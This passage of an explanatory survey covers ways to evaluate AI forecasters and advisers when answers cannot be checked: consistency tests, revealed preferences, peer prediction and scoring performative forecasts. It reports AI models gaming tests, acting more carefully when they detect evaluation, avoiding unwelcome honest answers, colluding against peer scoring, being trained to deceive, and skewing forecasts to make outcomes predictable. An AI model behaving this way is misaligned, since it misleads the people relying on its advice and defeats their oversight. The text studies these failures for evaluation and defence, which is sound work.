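| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | Yes |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A in other words) | 0.57 | 0.13 | Yes |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 0.51 | 0.21 | Yes |
| And | P(A and B) is at most P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 | Yes |
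| Or | P(A or B) is at least P(A) and P(B), and at most their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 | Yes |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 | Yes |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 | No |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 | No |
| Chained conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) | 0.78 | 0.75 | No |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 | Yes |
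| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 | |

The conditional check tracked accuracy well on both sets of questions. The negation check did so on only one set, and on the other, the news questions, more consistent forecasters were slightly less accurate. Part of the overall correlation exists because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. Paleka and colleagues found that error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier score, not far below those for the ten checks combined. They also tested only a limited selection of forecasters.

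OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of the time, failed the negation check on more than half of the pairs in each of the two sets. Paleka and colleagues also released 3,000 checks on events up to 2028, which evaluators can use before anyone knows the answers.

### Newer models

Andrews and Sarkar ran the linear program on 15 recent models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Each model saw 60 days of returns for an unnamed company's shares and forecast the next day's return. The researchers divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked in separate sessions for the probability of each of the 14 events that can be built from those ranges. In one set of answers, two neighbouring ranges had probabilities of 40.00 and 38.33 per cent, but the two together had 81.67 per cent. A bettor could gain 0.011 per unit staked, whatever happened, by spreading the stake over those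 three events.

The average sure loss ranged from 0.002 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, but the two rankings largely agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91. On the same 100 cases, consistency distinguished 101 of the 105 pairs of models, while the Brier score distinguished 32.

Further tests on GPT-OSS-120B showed how much depends on the way the evaluator asks:

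- Putting all 14 questions in one prompt reduced the sure loss almost to zero. An evaluator who asks linked questions together will therefore miss contradictions that users would meet in separate conversations.
- Irrelevant remarks usually made the model less consistent. One of them was "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way."
- Sets of questions with closer logical links produced larger losses than sets of the same size with looser links.
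- For returns two, five and ten years ahead, the sure loss was 0.007 to 0.008, about four times the figure for the next day.

Models can look more consistent when the checks are easy. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent scores for most models on two simple checks, one for mutually exclusive outcomes and one for events that imply other events.

### Making forecasts consistent

An evaluator that finds a contradiction may want to correct it, but can't tell from consistency alone which answer to change. Yuan and colleagues use the figures from the rainfall example, in which the adviser gives 40 per cent to the broader event and 50 per cent to the narrower one. The smallest correction makes both 45. If the true probabilities are 50 and 40, both forecasts improve. If they are 40 and 30, the correction makes the broader forecast wrong when it had been right.

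Researchers compared several ways of correcting GPT-5.1's forecasts on questions from ForecastBench. Their own method trains a smaller model to revise linked forecasts after reading the reasoning behind all of them.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations among outcomes that should add up to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten forecasts per question | −6.6% | −42% |
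| Smallest correction that removes all contradictions | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model without special training | +4.0% | −100% |

The untrained model removed every contradiction from the forecasts but made them less accurate. The trained model improved the Brier score by 9.3 per cent with the written reasoning and by 2.7 per cent without it, so most of its gain came from the evidence in that reasoning rather than from the rules of probability.

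Training a model for accuracy does not reliably make it consistent either. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a small model trained on the outcomes of past events. The model's violations of Paleka and colleagues' consistency checks fell 15 per cent overall and 75 per cent on the "and" check, but rose 46 per cent on the negation check.

### Consistency in recommendations

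An evaluator can look for contradictions between recommendations even though a recommendation contains no probability. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases, it denied bail but then granted it when they made the suspect's criminal record worse. This check requires only one value judgment, that a worse record should never help a suspect get bail.

Other contradictions can be found without even that. Suppose the adviser recommends evacuating over laying sandbags, laying sandbags over waiting, and waiting over evacuating. Unless the adviser is breaking ties between equally good options, no utility function can explain these choices, because evacuating would need a higher utility than itself.

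Economists have developed revealed-preference tests to look for such contradictions in people's purchases, and Andrews proposes applying these tests to language models. Suppose the council asks in May and again in June how to spend £10,000 on flood equipment.

| Month | Pallet of sandbags | Pump | Recommended purchase | Cost of the other month's purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | £1,000 | £2,000 | 2 pallets, 4 pumps | £8,000 |
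| June | £2,000 | £1,000 | 4 pallets, 2 pumps | £8,000 |

In May, the council could have bought June's equipment and had £2,000 left for more. If more equipment is always better, the adviser's May recommendation means that it values May's purchase above June's. By the same reasoning, its June recommendation means that it values June's purchase above May's. No utility function that rises with the amount of equipment can explain both recommendations.

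Under the general rule, called the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, if a series of choices shows that one purchase is at least as good as another, the adviser must never choose the other when the first would have cost less. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases obeys this rule exactly when some utility function that rises with every good can explain them. The assumption that more is better is essential because an adviser that values everything equally could make any choice.

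The size of a violation depends on how far the evaluator must shrink the budgets before the contradiction disappears. In the example, the contradiction disappears once the budgets fall below £8,000, or 80 per cent of the original, so the violation is 0.2. Andrews cites a 2023 experiment in which GPT-3.5's average violation was below 0.003, smaller than people's average in similar experiments. But the experiment used only two goods and a limited number of budgets, and problems with more of either would create more opportunities for contradictions.

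An adviser's forecasts and recommendations can also be inconsistent with each other. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) asked models for the probability that a patient had a disease and, separately, for a decision, then worked out which relative weights on missed cases and false alarms best explained the decisions. The council can use the same method to find its adviser's weighting without stating its own. If the adviser recommends evacuation once its forecast probability of a flood passes 20 per cent, it is treating a missed flood as four times as bad as a needless evacuation.

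The models in that study were fairly consistent, but they struggled to describe the weighting behind their decisions or to adopt one the researchers gave them. An evaluator should therefore infer the weighting from the adviser's decisions rather than rely on the adviser's description of it.

Studies disagree about how consistent models' preferences are. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then carry out their choices. More capable models had fewer cycles like the one between evacuating, sandbags and waiting. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed list of choices, so they used a harder test. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, from least to most desirable, and had models choose between each version and 30 other statements. A consistent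 model should never choose a statement less often when it becomes more desirable. GPT-5.4 met this standard in 41.3 per cent of cases, or 58.6 per cent when it reasoned first, while a smaller version that reasoned first met it in 74.3 per cent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that such results depend on the prompt, the subject and the model version, and do not prove that a model has a stable utility function.

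### What recommendations reveal about preferences

Kops and Tsakas show in *Choice via AI* (2026) that an adviser whose recommendations match the council's wishes may still have different preferences. In their model, the adviser may misread the list of options, and it picks its favourite from the options it read. They assume only that adding options to the real list never removes one from the adviser's reading.

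Suppose the council prefers evacuation to sandbags and sandbags to waiting. The adviser recommends evacuation whenever it is on the list of options, and sandbags when the list contains only sandbags and waiting. Both recommendations match the council's ranking. But when waiting is the only option on the list, the adviser still recommends sandbags.

These answers show that the adviser prefers evacuation to sandbags. It recommended sandbags when they were the only option, so it must also have considered them on the longer lists from which it picked evacuation. But the answers don't show where it ranks waiting. Waiting could be its last choice, or it could be its favourite, which it keeps overlooking. If it is overlooking waiting, an update that fixed the misreading could lead it to recommend waiting during a flood.

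Kops and Tsakas prove that a preference ranking and a misreading of this kind can explain an adviser's recommendations exactly when the preferences they reveal never form a cycle. The evaluator needs stronger evidence to identify the whole ranking. It is enough if the adviser always recommends something on the list, even when there is only one option, and satisfies the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under this axiom, an adviser that picks evacuation when sandbags are available never picks sandbags when evacuation is available. Even then, the council must state its own ranking to find out whether the adviser shares it.

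### How an adviser can be consistent and useless

Paleka and colleagues point out that a bad forecaster could pass the paraphrase, negation and expected-evidence checks by answering 50 per cent to everything. By the rules in their table, it would pass seven of the ten checks and fail the three that best tracked accuracy on the news questions. An evaluator should therefore include conditional questions and sets of three or more rival outcomes, since giving 50 per cent to each of three outcomes adds up to 150 per cent.

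A slightly cleverer adviser can pass every check. Andrews and Sarkar describe a forecaster that is certain all share prices will rise by exactly 150 per cent. Its forecasts are absurd, but they never contradict one another. An adviser could likewise assume that the valley gets 900 millimetres of rain every year and work out every answer from that.

Developers can also patch an adviser to pass a known check. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asked GPT-4o-mini a question along with a linked one, then adjusted the answers to remove the contradiction. The forecaster became more consistent on the patched checks, but did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, strong contradictions between answers to opposite questions fell from 10.9 to 2.9 per cent, but those between answers to reworded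 questions rose from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent. An evaluator can detect patching by keeping some types of check secret and comparing the adviser's results on the secret and published checks.

An adviser can be consistent and still serve someone else's aims. A company that sells dams could build an adviser that starts from an exaggerated forecast of heavy rain and correctly derives all its other answers from it. A model's own preferences can have a similar effect. All 20 models that Wang and colleagues tested tended to avoid questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome, and an adviser could do that while remaining perfectly consistent. A model may also recognise a test and answer more carefully than it does for ordinary users.

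Paleka and colleagues expect that passing many different checks is hard without a consistent model of the world. They also suggest having an adversarial AI write checks that it predicts the adviser will fail, and *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes training language models against such an adversary. Some evidence suggests that adversarial checks would make the test harder. When Fluri and colleagues searched for chess positions that would confuse Leela, they found up to nine times as many large contradictions as with random positions. Patching the adviser to pass one check would also help little, because the adversary could choose another.

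But an adviser's answers can be consistent and still wrong. An adversary who tests only for logical consistency cannot catch an adviser that assumes 900 millimetres of rain every year. Paleka and colleagues also warn that the link between consistency and accuracy may weaken once developers train for consistency. Passing the checks is only weak evidence that the answers are right, although a contradiction proves that at least one is wrong. The council should therefore mix questions about next month's rainfall with those about 2080, because an adviser that always assumes the same rainfall would soon be wrong about the near-term ones.

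## Comparing advisers' answers when nothing can be verified

The council will never learn the answers to some of its questions. Suppose it asks whether the clay core of its levee is sound, which nobody can find out without digging up the levee. One adviser could answer consistently and still be wrong. But if the council asks two advisers, it can score each of them by how well its answer predicts the other's, without knowing the correct answer. Economists call this peer prediction.

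### Why paying for agreement fails

The council might reward the advisers when their answers match. Suppose half of all levees like this one have sound cores, and each adviser studies its own survey data. A sound core looks sound to an adviser 85 per cent of the time, and a weak core looks sound 45 per cent of the time. These numbers come from an example in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004), which named the peer-prediction method.

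Suppose one adviser's data point to a weak core. By Bayes' rule, that adviser should put the chance of a sound core at 21 per cent. The chance that the other adviser's data point to a sound core is then 0.21 × 0.85 + 0.79 × 0.45, or 54 per cent. An adviser that wants to match the other's honest answer should therefore say "sound", even though it believes the core is probably weak. If both advisers reason this way, the council hears "sound" every time.

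### Scoring an answer by what it predicts

Miller and colleagues' method works as follows:

1. The council asks each adviser separately whether the core is sound.
2. It turns one adviser's answer into a forecast of the other's. If the first adviser says "sound", the forecast is a 71 per cent chance that the other will too. If it says "weak", the forecast is 54 per cent.
3. It compares the forecast with the other adviser's actual answer, using a proper scoring rule.
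4. It swaps the advisers and repeats the calculation.

The table shows the penalty an adviser should expect under the logarithmic score if the other adviser is honest.

| What the adviser's data show | Penalty for saying "sound" | Penalty for saying "weak" |
|---|---|---|
| Sound core | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Weak core | 0.75 | 0.69 |

Honesty has the lower penalty in both rows. An adviser that sees a weak core believes there is a 54 per cent chance that the other adviser will say "sound", and the council uses that forecast only if the adviser answers honestly.

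The council needs to know the 71 and 54 per cent figures, which it could estimate from the advisers' past answers about many levees. The adviser must also agree with those figures. Miller and colleagues warn that an adviser with extra information about its peer may slant its answer toward what it expects the peer to say.

Advisers also usually know more than a yes-or-no answer can express. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo and Kash, 2025) shows that most equilibria of several well-known methods disappear in that case. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no adviser gains by changing its own strategy alone. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Yu, 2026) offers a method for rankings that allows for this richer knowledge. If the advisers ranked stretches of the levee from weakest to strongest, each adviser's reward would rise with the number of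 pairs it put in the same order as a randomly chosen peer.

### Equilibria in which nobody is informative

Honesty is an equilibrium in the levee example, but so is always saying "sound". If one adviser always says "sound", the other does best to do the same. Each then has a penalty of 0.34, compared with an average of 0.63 when both are honest, so the advisers do better by giving the council no information.

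People have found such equilibria in practice. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an experiment in which online workers played a simple peer-prediction game and could see what each combination of answers would pay. They soon coordinated on untruthful answers that paid more. People with no financial reason to be truthful were more honest. Other experiments, however, have found truthful reporting.

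One remedy is to ask many questions and subtract the agreement expected by chance. In the levee example, honest advisers agree 62.5 per cent of the time. Two advisers that each said "sound" at random 65 per cent of the time would agree 54.5 per cent of the time, so honest advisers earn the difference, 0.08 per question. Advisers that always say "sound" earn nothing, because their actual agreement and their chance agreement are both 100 per cent.

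This doesn't stop advisers from agreeing on something easy and irrelevant. Suppose half the levees have mown grass, and both advisers say "sound" whenever the grass is mown. They always agree, their chance agreement is 50 per cent, and they score 0.50 per question without looking at the core. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) proves that no method can guarantee that honesty rewards every adviser at least as well as every other equilibrium if it uses only the advisers' reports, without prior knowledge of how their information is distributed.

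Gao and colleagues recommend a few trusted checks instead. The council could drill into a small random sample of levees, reward advisers for matching those results, and pay a flat amount for the rest. Honesty can then be an adviser's best strategy whatever the others do. They also compared this scheme with methods that combine trusted checks and peer prediction. It needed fewer checks to make honesty the best-paying choice than every applicable method they knew of.

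### Peer prediction with language models

A language model can estimate how much one written answer helps to predict another, so the council does not have to make the forecasts itself. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) presents a scoring method based on these estimates. The method uses a separate model, called the predictor here, which may be much weaker than the advisers.

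The predictor reads three earlier questions with both advisers' answers, then the new question with the first adviser's answer. The researchers record the probability it gives to the exact text of the second adviser's answer, and repeat the process without showing it any of the first adviser's answers. The first adviser's score is

log P(second answer | first answer) − log P(second answer).

If seeing the first answer doubles the probability of the second, the score is ln 2, or about 0.69. The researchers add up the scores over all pairs of advisers.

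A puzzle in Qiu and colleagues' slides illustrates why knowing the right answer should help someone predict what others will say. A circle of radius 1 rolls once around a circle of radius 3. How many times does it turn? Most people say three, but the answer is four. Someone who knows this can often guess that others will say three, while someone who says three is unlikely to predict that anyone will say four.

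The paper proves that honesty is an equilibrium, and that every adviser expects at least as high a score in it as in any other equilibrium. The theorem assumes that the advisers and the predictor have the same prior beliefs, and that each adviser has only one private answer to report or distort. It therefore does not cover advisers that could all use the mown grass instead.

The experiments used 37,079 questions in 85 subjects, including mathematics, law and medicine. Models wrote out their full reasoning, and the researchers used the answer key only to check the results. In one experiment, they trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. (Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and their count is a rough measure of its size.) They then trained the model to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, which recovered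 most of the lost accuracy even though the predictor had only 135 million parameters. Training on ratings from a judge, a model asked directly how good each answer was, worked less well even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

The researchers also told some advisers to give false but convincing answers. Judges did worse than random guessing at identifying deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked with predictors over 100 times smaller than the advisers. They argue that a capable predictor can work out much of the answer alone, but a weak one relies on what it reads, so a misleading answer damages its predictions more. They found a similar pattern with a model that had learned, through ordinary training on human ratings, to mislead people.

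The trend across predictor sizes is not smooth. When the advisers were honest and deceptive versions of Qwen2.5-7B, the honest version scored higher on 80 per cent of questions with a 0.5-billion-parameter predictor, 77 per cent with 1.5 billion, 44 per cent with 3 billion and 74 per cent with 7 billion.

Picking out correct answers is harder than picking out honest advisers. The next table shows the correlation between scores and correctness for advisers with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

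| Parameters in predictor or judge | Peer prediction | Judge's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest predictor, wrong answers scored higher on average than correct ones. The correlations are low partly because they compare a continuous score with a right-or-wrong result. When averaged by subject, scores and accuracy had a correlation of 0.50 overall and 0.80 in mathematics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. An evaluator should therefore test several predictors on questions with known answers, in the subject where it needs advice, before trusting the scores.

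### Measuring whether answers share a source

Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, use a simpler question. They show a language model two answers and ask whether both seem to come from the same source, such as the same survey of the levee. Some pairs do and some don't. The score is

share of same-source pairs recognised + share of different-source pairs recognised − 1.

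If the model correctly identifies 90 per cent of the same-source pairs and 80 per cent of the others, the score is 0.7. Answers vague enough to fit any levee score about zero.

This score is a lower bound on a form of mutual information, which measures how much one answer reveals about another. An adviser can't increase the mutual information by rewriting or distorting what it knows. Shannon's measure, the standard one, is hard to use because an evaluator needs about 32 times as many pairs, in the worst case, to certify ten more bits of shared information. Robertson and Koyejo chose a measure with a fixed maximum to avoid this problem.

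The researchers tested the scoring method on translations, summaries and reviews of scientific papers, written by about 30 versions of GPT-4o-mini. They instructed some versions to be faithful and others to distort the source or make little effort. They then measured how often a pair of faithful answers scored higher than a pair with one faithful and one bad answer. This happened 70 to 77 per cent of the time for translations and summaries, but only 54 per cent for the paper reviews, where chance would give 50 per cent in each case.

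Attacks that changed the surface of the summaries of Reddit posts, for example by switching letters between upper and lower case or adding strings of X's, lowered the test's figure from 77 per cent to between 71 and 76. When the same model judged quality, it scored 54 to 67 per cent if it could see the source and about 50 per cent if it couldn't.

Answers can share information without being true. On news articles, summaries with an invented conspiracy theory scored 0.62, almost as high as the 0.64 for summaries written by people. The judge did worse, rating the conspiracy theory summaries far above the human ones. The researchers did not test advisers that pad their answers with as many details from the source as possible, which could raise the score while making the advice less useful.

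### What disagreement proves

The council can also learn something about the advisers' accuracy from how often they disagree, without any model of how they think. Suppose two advisers give yes-or-no answers about ten levees and disagree on four. One of them must be wrong on each of those four, so they can't both be more than 80 per cent accurate. If they agree on all ten, their shared accuracy could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses this asymmetry to build alarms that need no answer key.

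The method can work from counts alone. In one example, two graders compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers and said whether A was better, B was better or they tied. One grader chose A 5 times, B 10 times and a tie 10 times. The other, GPT-4, chose A 4 times, B 18 times and a tie 3 times. If eight pairs were in fact ties, GPT-4 can have recognised at most three of them. The evaluator doesn't know how many ties there were, so it has to consider every possible answer key. The smaller of the two graders' counts for each verdict are 4, 10 and 3, which add up to 17 of the 25 pairs. This means that under any answer key, the graders can't both have been more than 68 per cent accurate on every type of case. An evaluator that requires 70 per cent accuracy on each type knows that at least one grader has failed, but not which one.

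### Collusion, shared errors and checks for diversity

Every method that rewards advisers for matching or predicting one another is open to collusion. Miller and colleagues suggest choosing each adviser's peer at random after the answers are in, and bringing in an outside expert when the pattern of answers looks suspicious. Choosing peers at random does little against copies of one model, which may give the same wrong answer without communicating.

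Qiu and colleagues varied the number of deceptive advisers in a group of four. With a 7-billion-parameter predictor, deception scored better than honesty when at least two advisers were deceptive. With a 360-million-parameter predictor, honesty scored better when two were deceptive, but the results were mixed when three were.

Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One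 model from Google and another from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection between the models.

Shared errors also limit what a council can gain from a majority vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was 84.3 per cent accurate, while the best single model reached 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but it was often outvoted.

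An evaluator can check for diversity before relying on peer prediction:

1. Give all the advisers questions with known answers, similar to the ones it can't verify.
2. For each pair of advisers, count how often both give the same wrong answer.
3. Compare this with the number expected if their errors were unrelated. If each is wrong on 20 per cent of yes-or-no questions, both should be wrong on about 4 per cent. If both are wrong on 15 per cent, they share most of their errors.
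4. Treat advisers that share most of their errors as one adviser.

On multiple-choice questions, some wrong options tempt almost everyone. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore computes its baseline from how often other models choose the same wrong answer to a question.

The group also has to be large. If only one adviser has noticed a badger sett in the levee, mentioning it may not help predict the other advisers' answers, so that adviser may gain nothing by reporting the most important fact. Qiu and colleagues suggest a large and varied group, so that no adviser can be sure it is the only one that knows something, but they call this a heuristic rather than a solution.

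The paper's second theorem drops the assumption that advisers and predictors share prior beliefs, and instead assumes they are drawn independently from one varied population. For a yes-or-no question with moderate variation in beliefs (the paper's two measures of it adding up to 1), about 630 advisers and 630 predictors are enough to guarantee, with 95 per cent probability, that no adviser expects to gain more than 0.1 by lying. The main experiments on deceptive training used four advisers and one predictor, so their results do not depend on this guarantee.

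## Scoring forecasts that change what they predict

Suppose the council publishes a forecast that the water will trap 200 people, and most of those people leave town. If the water traps only 15, the forecast looks badly wrong, although it kept nearly everyone safe. Unlike the state of the levee's clay core, this outcome is easy to observe. But because the forecast helped to cause the outcome, the council can't score that forecast as it would score a forecast of the river's height.

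Researchers call such forecasts performative. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, traces the word to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance, such as a promise, performs an action. A performative forecast can defeat itself, like the flood warning, or fulfil itself, as when a forecast that petrol will run out sends drivers to the pumps.

Proper scores lose their guarantee here. When an event has a fixed probability *p*, the adviser's report *r* affects only the (*r* − *p*)² part of its expected Brier score, so honesty is best. Now let *q*(*r*) be the probability of the event once the adviser has published *r*. The expected score becomes

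*q*(*r*)(1 − *q*(*r*)) + (*r* − *q*(*r*))².

The adviser can improve this score by bringing its forecast closer to the probability that results from it, which lowers the second term, or by making the outcome more predictable, which lowers the first.

### A ward where no forecast comes true

Hudson describes an intensive-care ward that gives extra care to patients whose forecast chance of dying is above 70 per cent. Among one type of patient, 90 per cent die without the extra care and 20 per cent die with it.

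| Forecast chance of death | Extra care? | Actual chance of death | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 90% | 0.58 |
| 70% | No | 90% | 0.13 |
| 71% | Yes | 20% | 0.42 |
| 90% | Yes | 20% | 0.65 |

No forecast matches the death rate that follows it. If the adviser forecasts a 70 per cent risk of death or less, the patients don't get the extra care and 90 per cent of them die. If it forecasts more, they get the care and 20 per cent die. The adviser gets its best score, 0.9 × 0.3² + 0.1 × 0.7² = 0.13, by forecasting exactly 70 per cent, the highest forecast at which patients don't get the extra care.

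Switching to another value-neutral, strictly proper score would not help. Under any such score, a forecast of a 70 per cent risk of death scores better when the patient dies than when the patient lives, so the adviser gains if more patients die.

The sudden jump at 70 per cent rules out a correct forecast. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, point out that at least one forecast must be correct if the outcome responds to the forecast without jumps. Suppose the ward gave extra care to a share of these patients equal to the forecast, *r*. The chance of death would be 0.9 − 0.7*r*, and a forecast of 53 per cent would be correct. But far fewer patients would die if the ward gave all of them extra care. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate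 Performative Predictions*, caution that a forecast can be correct even when the outcome is undesirable.

### Self-confirming forecasts and the pull towards predictability

A forecast *r* is self-confirming if it equals *q*(*r*), the probability that results from publishing it. This makes *r* a fixed point of *q*. Oesterheld and colleagues use self-confirming forecasts as their standard of honesty, because a reader can rely on them even after everyone else has read them.

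There may be several. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The chance of a run is

*q*(*r*) = *r* − 1.5(*r* − 0.1)(*r* − 0.6)(*r* − 0.9),

so forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent all come true.

| Forecast chance of a run | Resulting chance of a run | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8% | 0.078 |
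| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.054 |

The AI gets its best score by announcing that a run is certain, which very nearly makes it so. Even if it could publish only self-confirming forecasts, it would do better with 10 or 90 per cent than with 60, because an accurate forecast of *r* has an expected score of *r*(1 − *r*), and lower scores are better. This expected score is the base uncertainty from the section on calibration, which an adviser can change by forecasting a bank run, though not by forecasting what a river will do.

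The Brier score is value-neutral, so it treats a bank that almost certainly survives and one that almost certainly fails as equally good. Hudson cites an extreme version of this worry, that dead people are more predictable than living ones.

### How far the best report strays

In the bank example, the adviser can choose between several self-confirming forecasts, but an adviser can have a reason to misreport even when there is only one. Suppose that when the adviser forecasts *r*, the chance of a petrol shortage is 0.2 + 0.2(*r* − 0.2), so that only a forecast of 20 per cent is accurate. If the adviser lowers its forecast to 19 per cent, the chance of a shortage falls to 19.8 per cent. This makes the outcome more predictable, which improves the adviser's expected score by 0.0012, while the forecast's inaccuracy worsens it by only 0.00006.

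The penalty grows with the square of the gap, so the adviser eventually stops widening it. Its best report is 10 per cent, which reduces the chance of a shortage to 18 per cent and improves its score from 0.160 to 0.154. In a town where the self-confirming forecast is 80 per cent, its best report is 90 per cent, which makes shortages more common.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper score avoids this problem in every case. They also show that if the influence of forecasts varies smoothly and at random, the best report is almost never self-confirming. In terms of the convex curve *G* that describes a proper score, the error for a yes-or-no question is at most

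|*r* − *q*(*r*)| ≤ |*q*′(*r*)| × |*G*′(*r*)| / *G*″(*r*),

where *q*′ is the change in the outcome's probability per unit change in the forecast. For the Brier score the limit is |*q*′(*r*)| × |*r* − ½|. In the petrol example this is 0.2 × 0.4, or 8 percentage points, exactly the gap between the 10 per cent forecast and the 18 per cent that results.

They also simulated 948 random environments with five possible outcomes. The best report differed from the resulting probabilities by 0.10 on average, and from the self-confirming forecast by 0.15. (These distances are the square root of the summed squared differences.)

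The direction of the misreport depends on how people react. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) compares two cases. If outcomes drift towards the forecast, as in the petrol shortage, the adviser exaggerates. In the other case, an extreme forecast makes the outcome less certain. For example, a candidate's supporters may stay at home if a forecaster calls victory certain. The adviser then moves its forecast towards 50 per cent.

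Chan proposes paying the adviser a flat fee and auditing its forecasts, with an expected penalty that grows with the distance between the forecast and the true probability. The adviser then has nothing to gain from influencing the outcome. But the audit has to detect misreporting, and an inaccurate forecast may look as plausible as an accurate one. Chan also notes that it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

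### Changing the score

The evaluator can reduce the error by choosing a curve that makes *G*′/*G*″ small everywhere. Oesterheld and colleagues use an exponential curve, with *G*′(*r*) = e^(*Kr*). The ratio is then 1/*K*, so the evaluator can make the error as small as it likes by raising *K*. In the petrol example, *K* = 20 keeps the error within one percentage point.

The drawback is that the penalty for a misreport depends heavily on the true probability. With *K* = 20, a small misreport lowers the adviser's expected score about nine million times as much when the true probability is 90 per cent as when it is 10 per cent. A model trained on such a score could learn to forecast well near 90 per cent and badly near 10. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under every score with this kind of guarantee, the penalty varies exponentially.

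This score also favours the highest of several self-confirming forecasts, so it would reward the newspaper's AI for forecasting a 90 per cent chance of a bank run. A symmetric curve, such as *G*(*r*) = cosh(*K*(*r* − ½)), has the same limit on errors and scores forecasts of 10 and 90 per cent equally, but the AI would still score better with either of them than with 60 per cent.

This kind of remedy fails with three or more outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, when a forecast has little influence, the tightest limit on error that any proper score can guarantee grows at least in proportion to that influence.

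Boeken and colleagues propose scoring only the gap between the forecast, *r*, and the probability that results from it, *q*(*r*). The evaluator never observes *q*(*r*), but it can estimate the squared gap from two independent outcomes, *o*₁ and *o*₂, that follow the same forecast, because the product (*r* − *o*₁)(*r* − *o*₂) has an expected value of (*r* − *q*(*r*))². This expected value is zero for every self-confirming forecast, so the adviser gains nothing by making the world more predictable.

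This works for large groups of similar cases but not for a bank that can fail only once. It also doesn't solve the problem in the ward example, where a forecast of 70 per cent still has the smallest gap. Boeken and colleagues also propose asking for a separate forecast for each action people might take in response, but this creates its own incentive problems.

### Would an adviser seek this influence?

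So far the calculations show only which reports would earn the best scores. If a model is trained on last year's floods, its forecasts can't have changed those outcomes. Each step of ordinary training moves the forecasts towards what happened and treats the outcome as fixed. The model's forecasts may still influence people who read them, but its training has not rewarded it for that influence.

Hudson lists four ways in which a model could nevertheless come to exploit its influence:

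- **Search.** The model compares possible reports and picks the one with the best expected score, either by design or because it learned to.
- **Selection.** Developers or customers keep the models that score best and drop the rest.
- **Generalisation.** The model learns to pursue good scores on historical data, then does the same where its forecasts affect outcomes.
- **Other training methods.** Developers build the model with something other than the usual small corrections.

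Selection can have this effect even if every adviser is honest. Suppose three newspapers in similar towns each have an AI that forecasts bank runs. One always says 10 per cent, one 60 and one 90, and bank runs then happen at the forecast rate in each town. A publisher who keeps the advisers with the best Brier scores will drop the one that says 60 per cent. The other two score equally well, so the publisher has no reason to prefer the one that says 10 per cent, although the town with the 90 per cent forecast has nine times as many bank runs.

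### People who adapt to an AI's predictions

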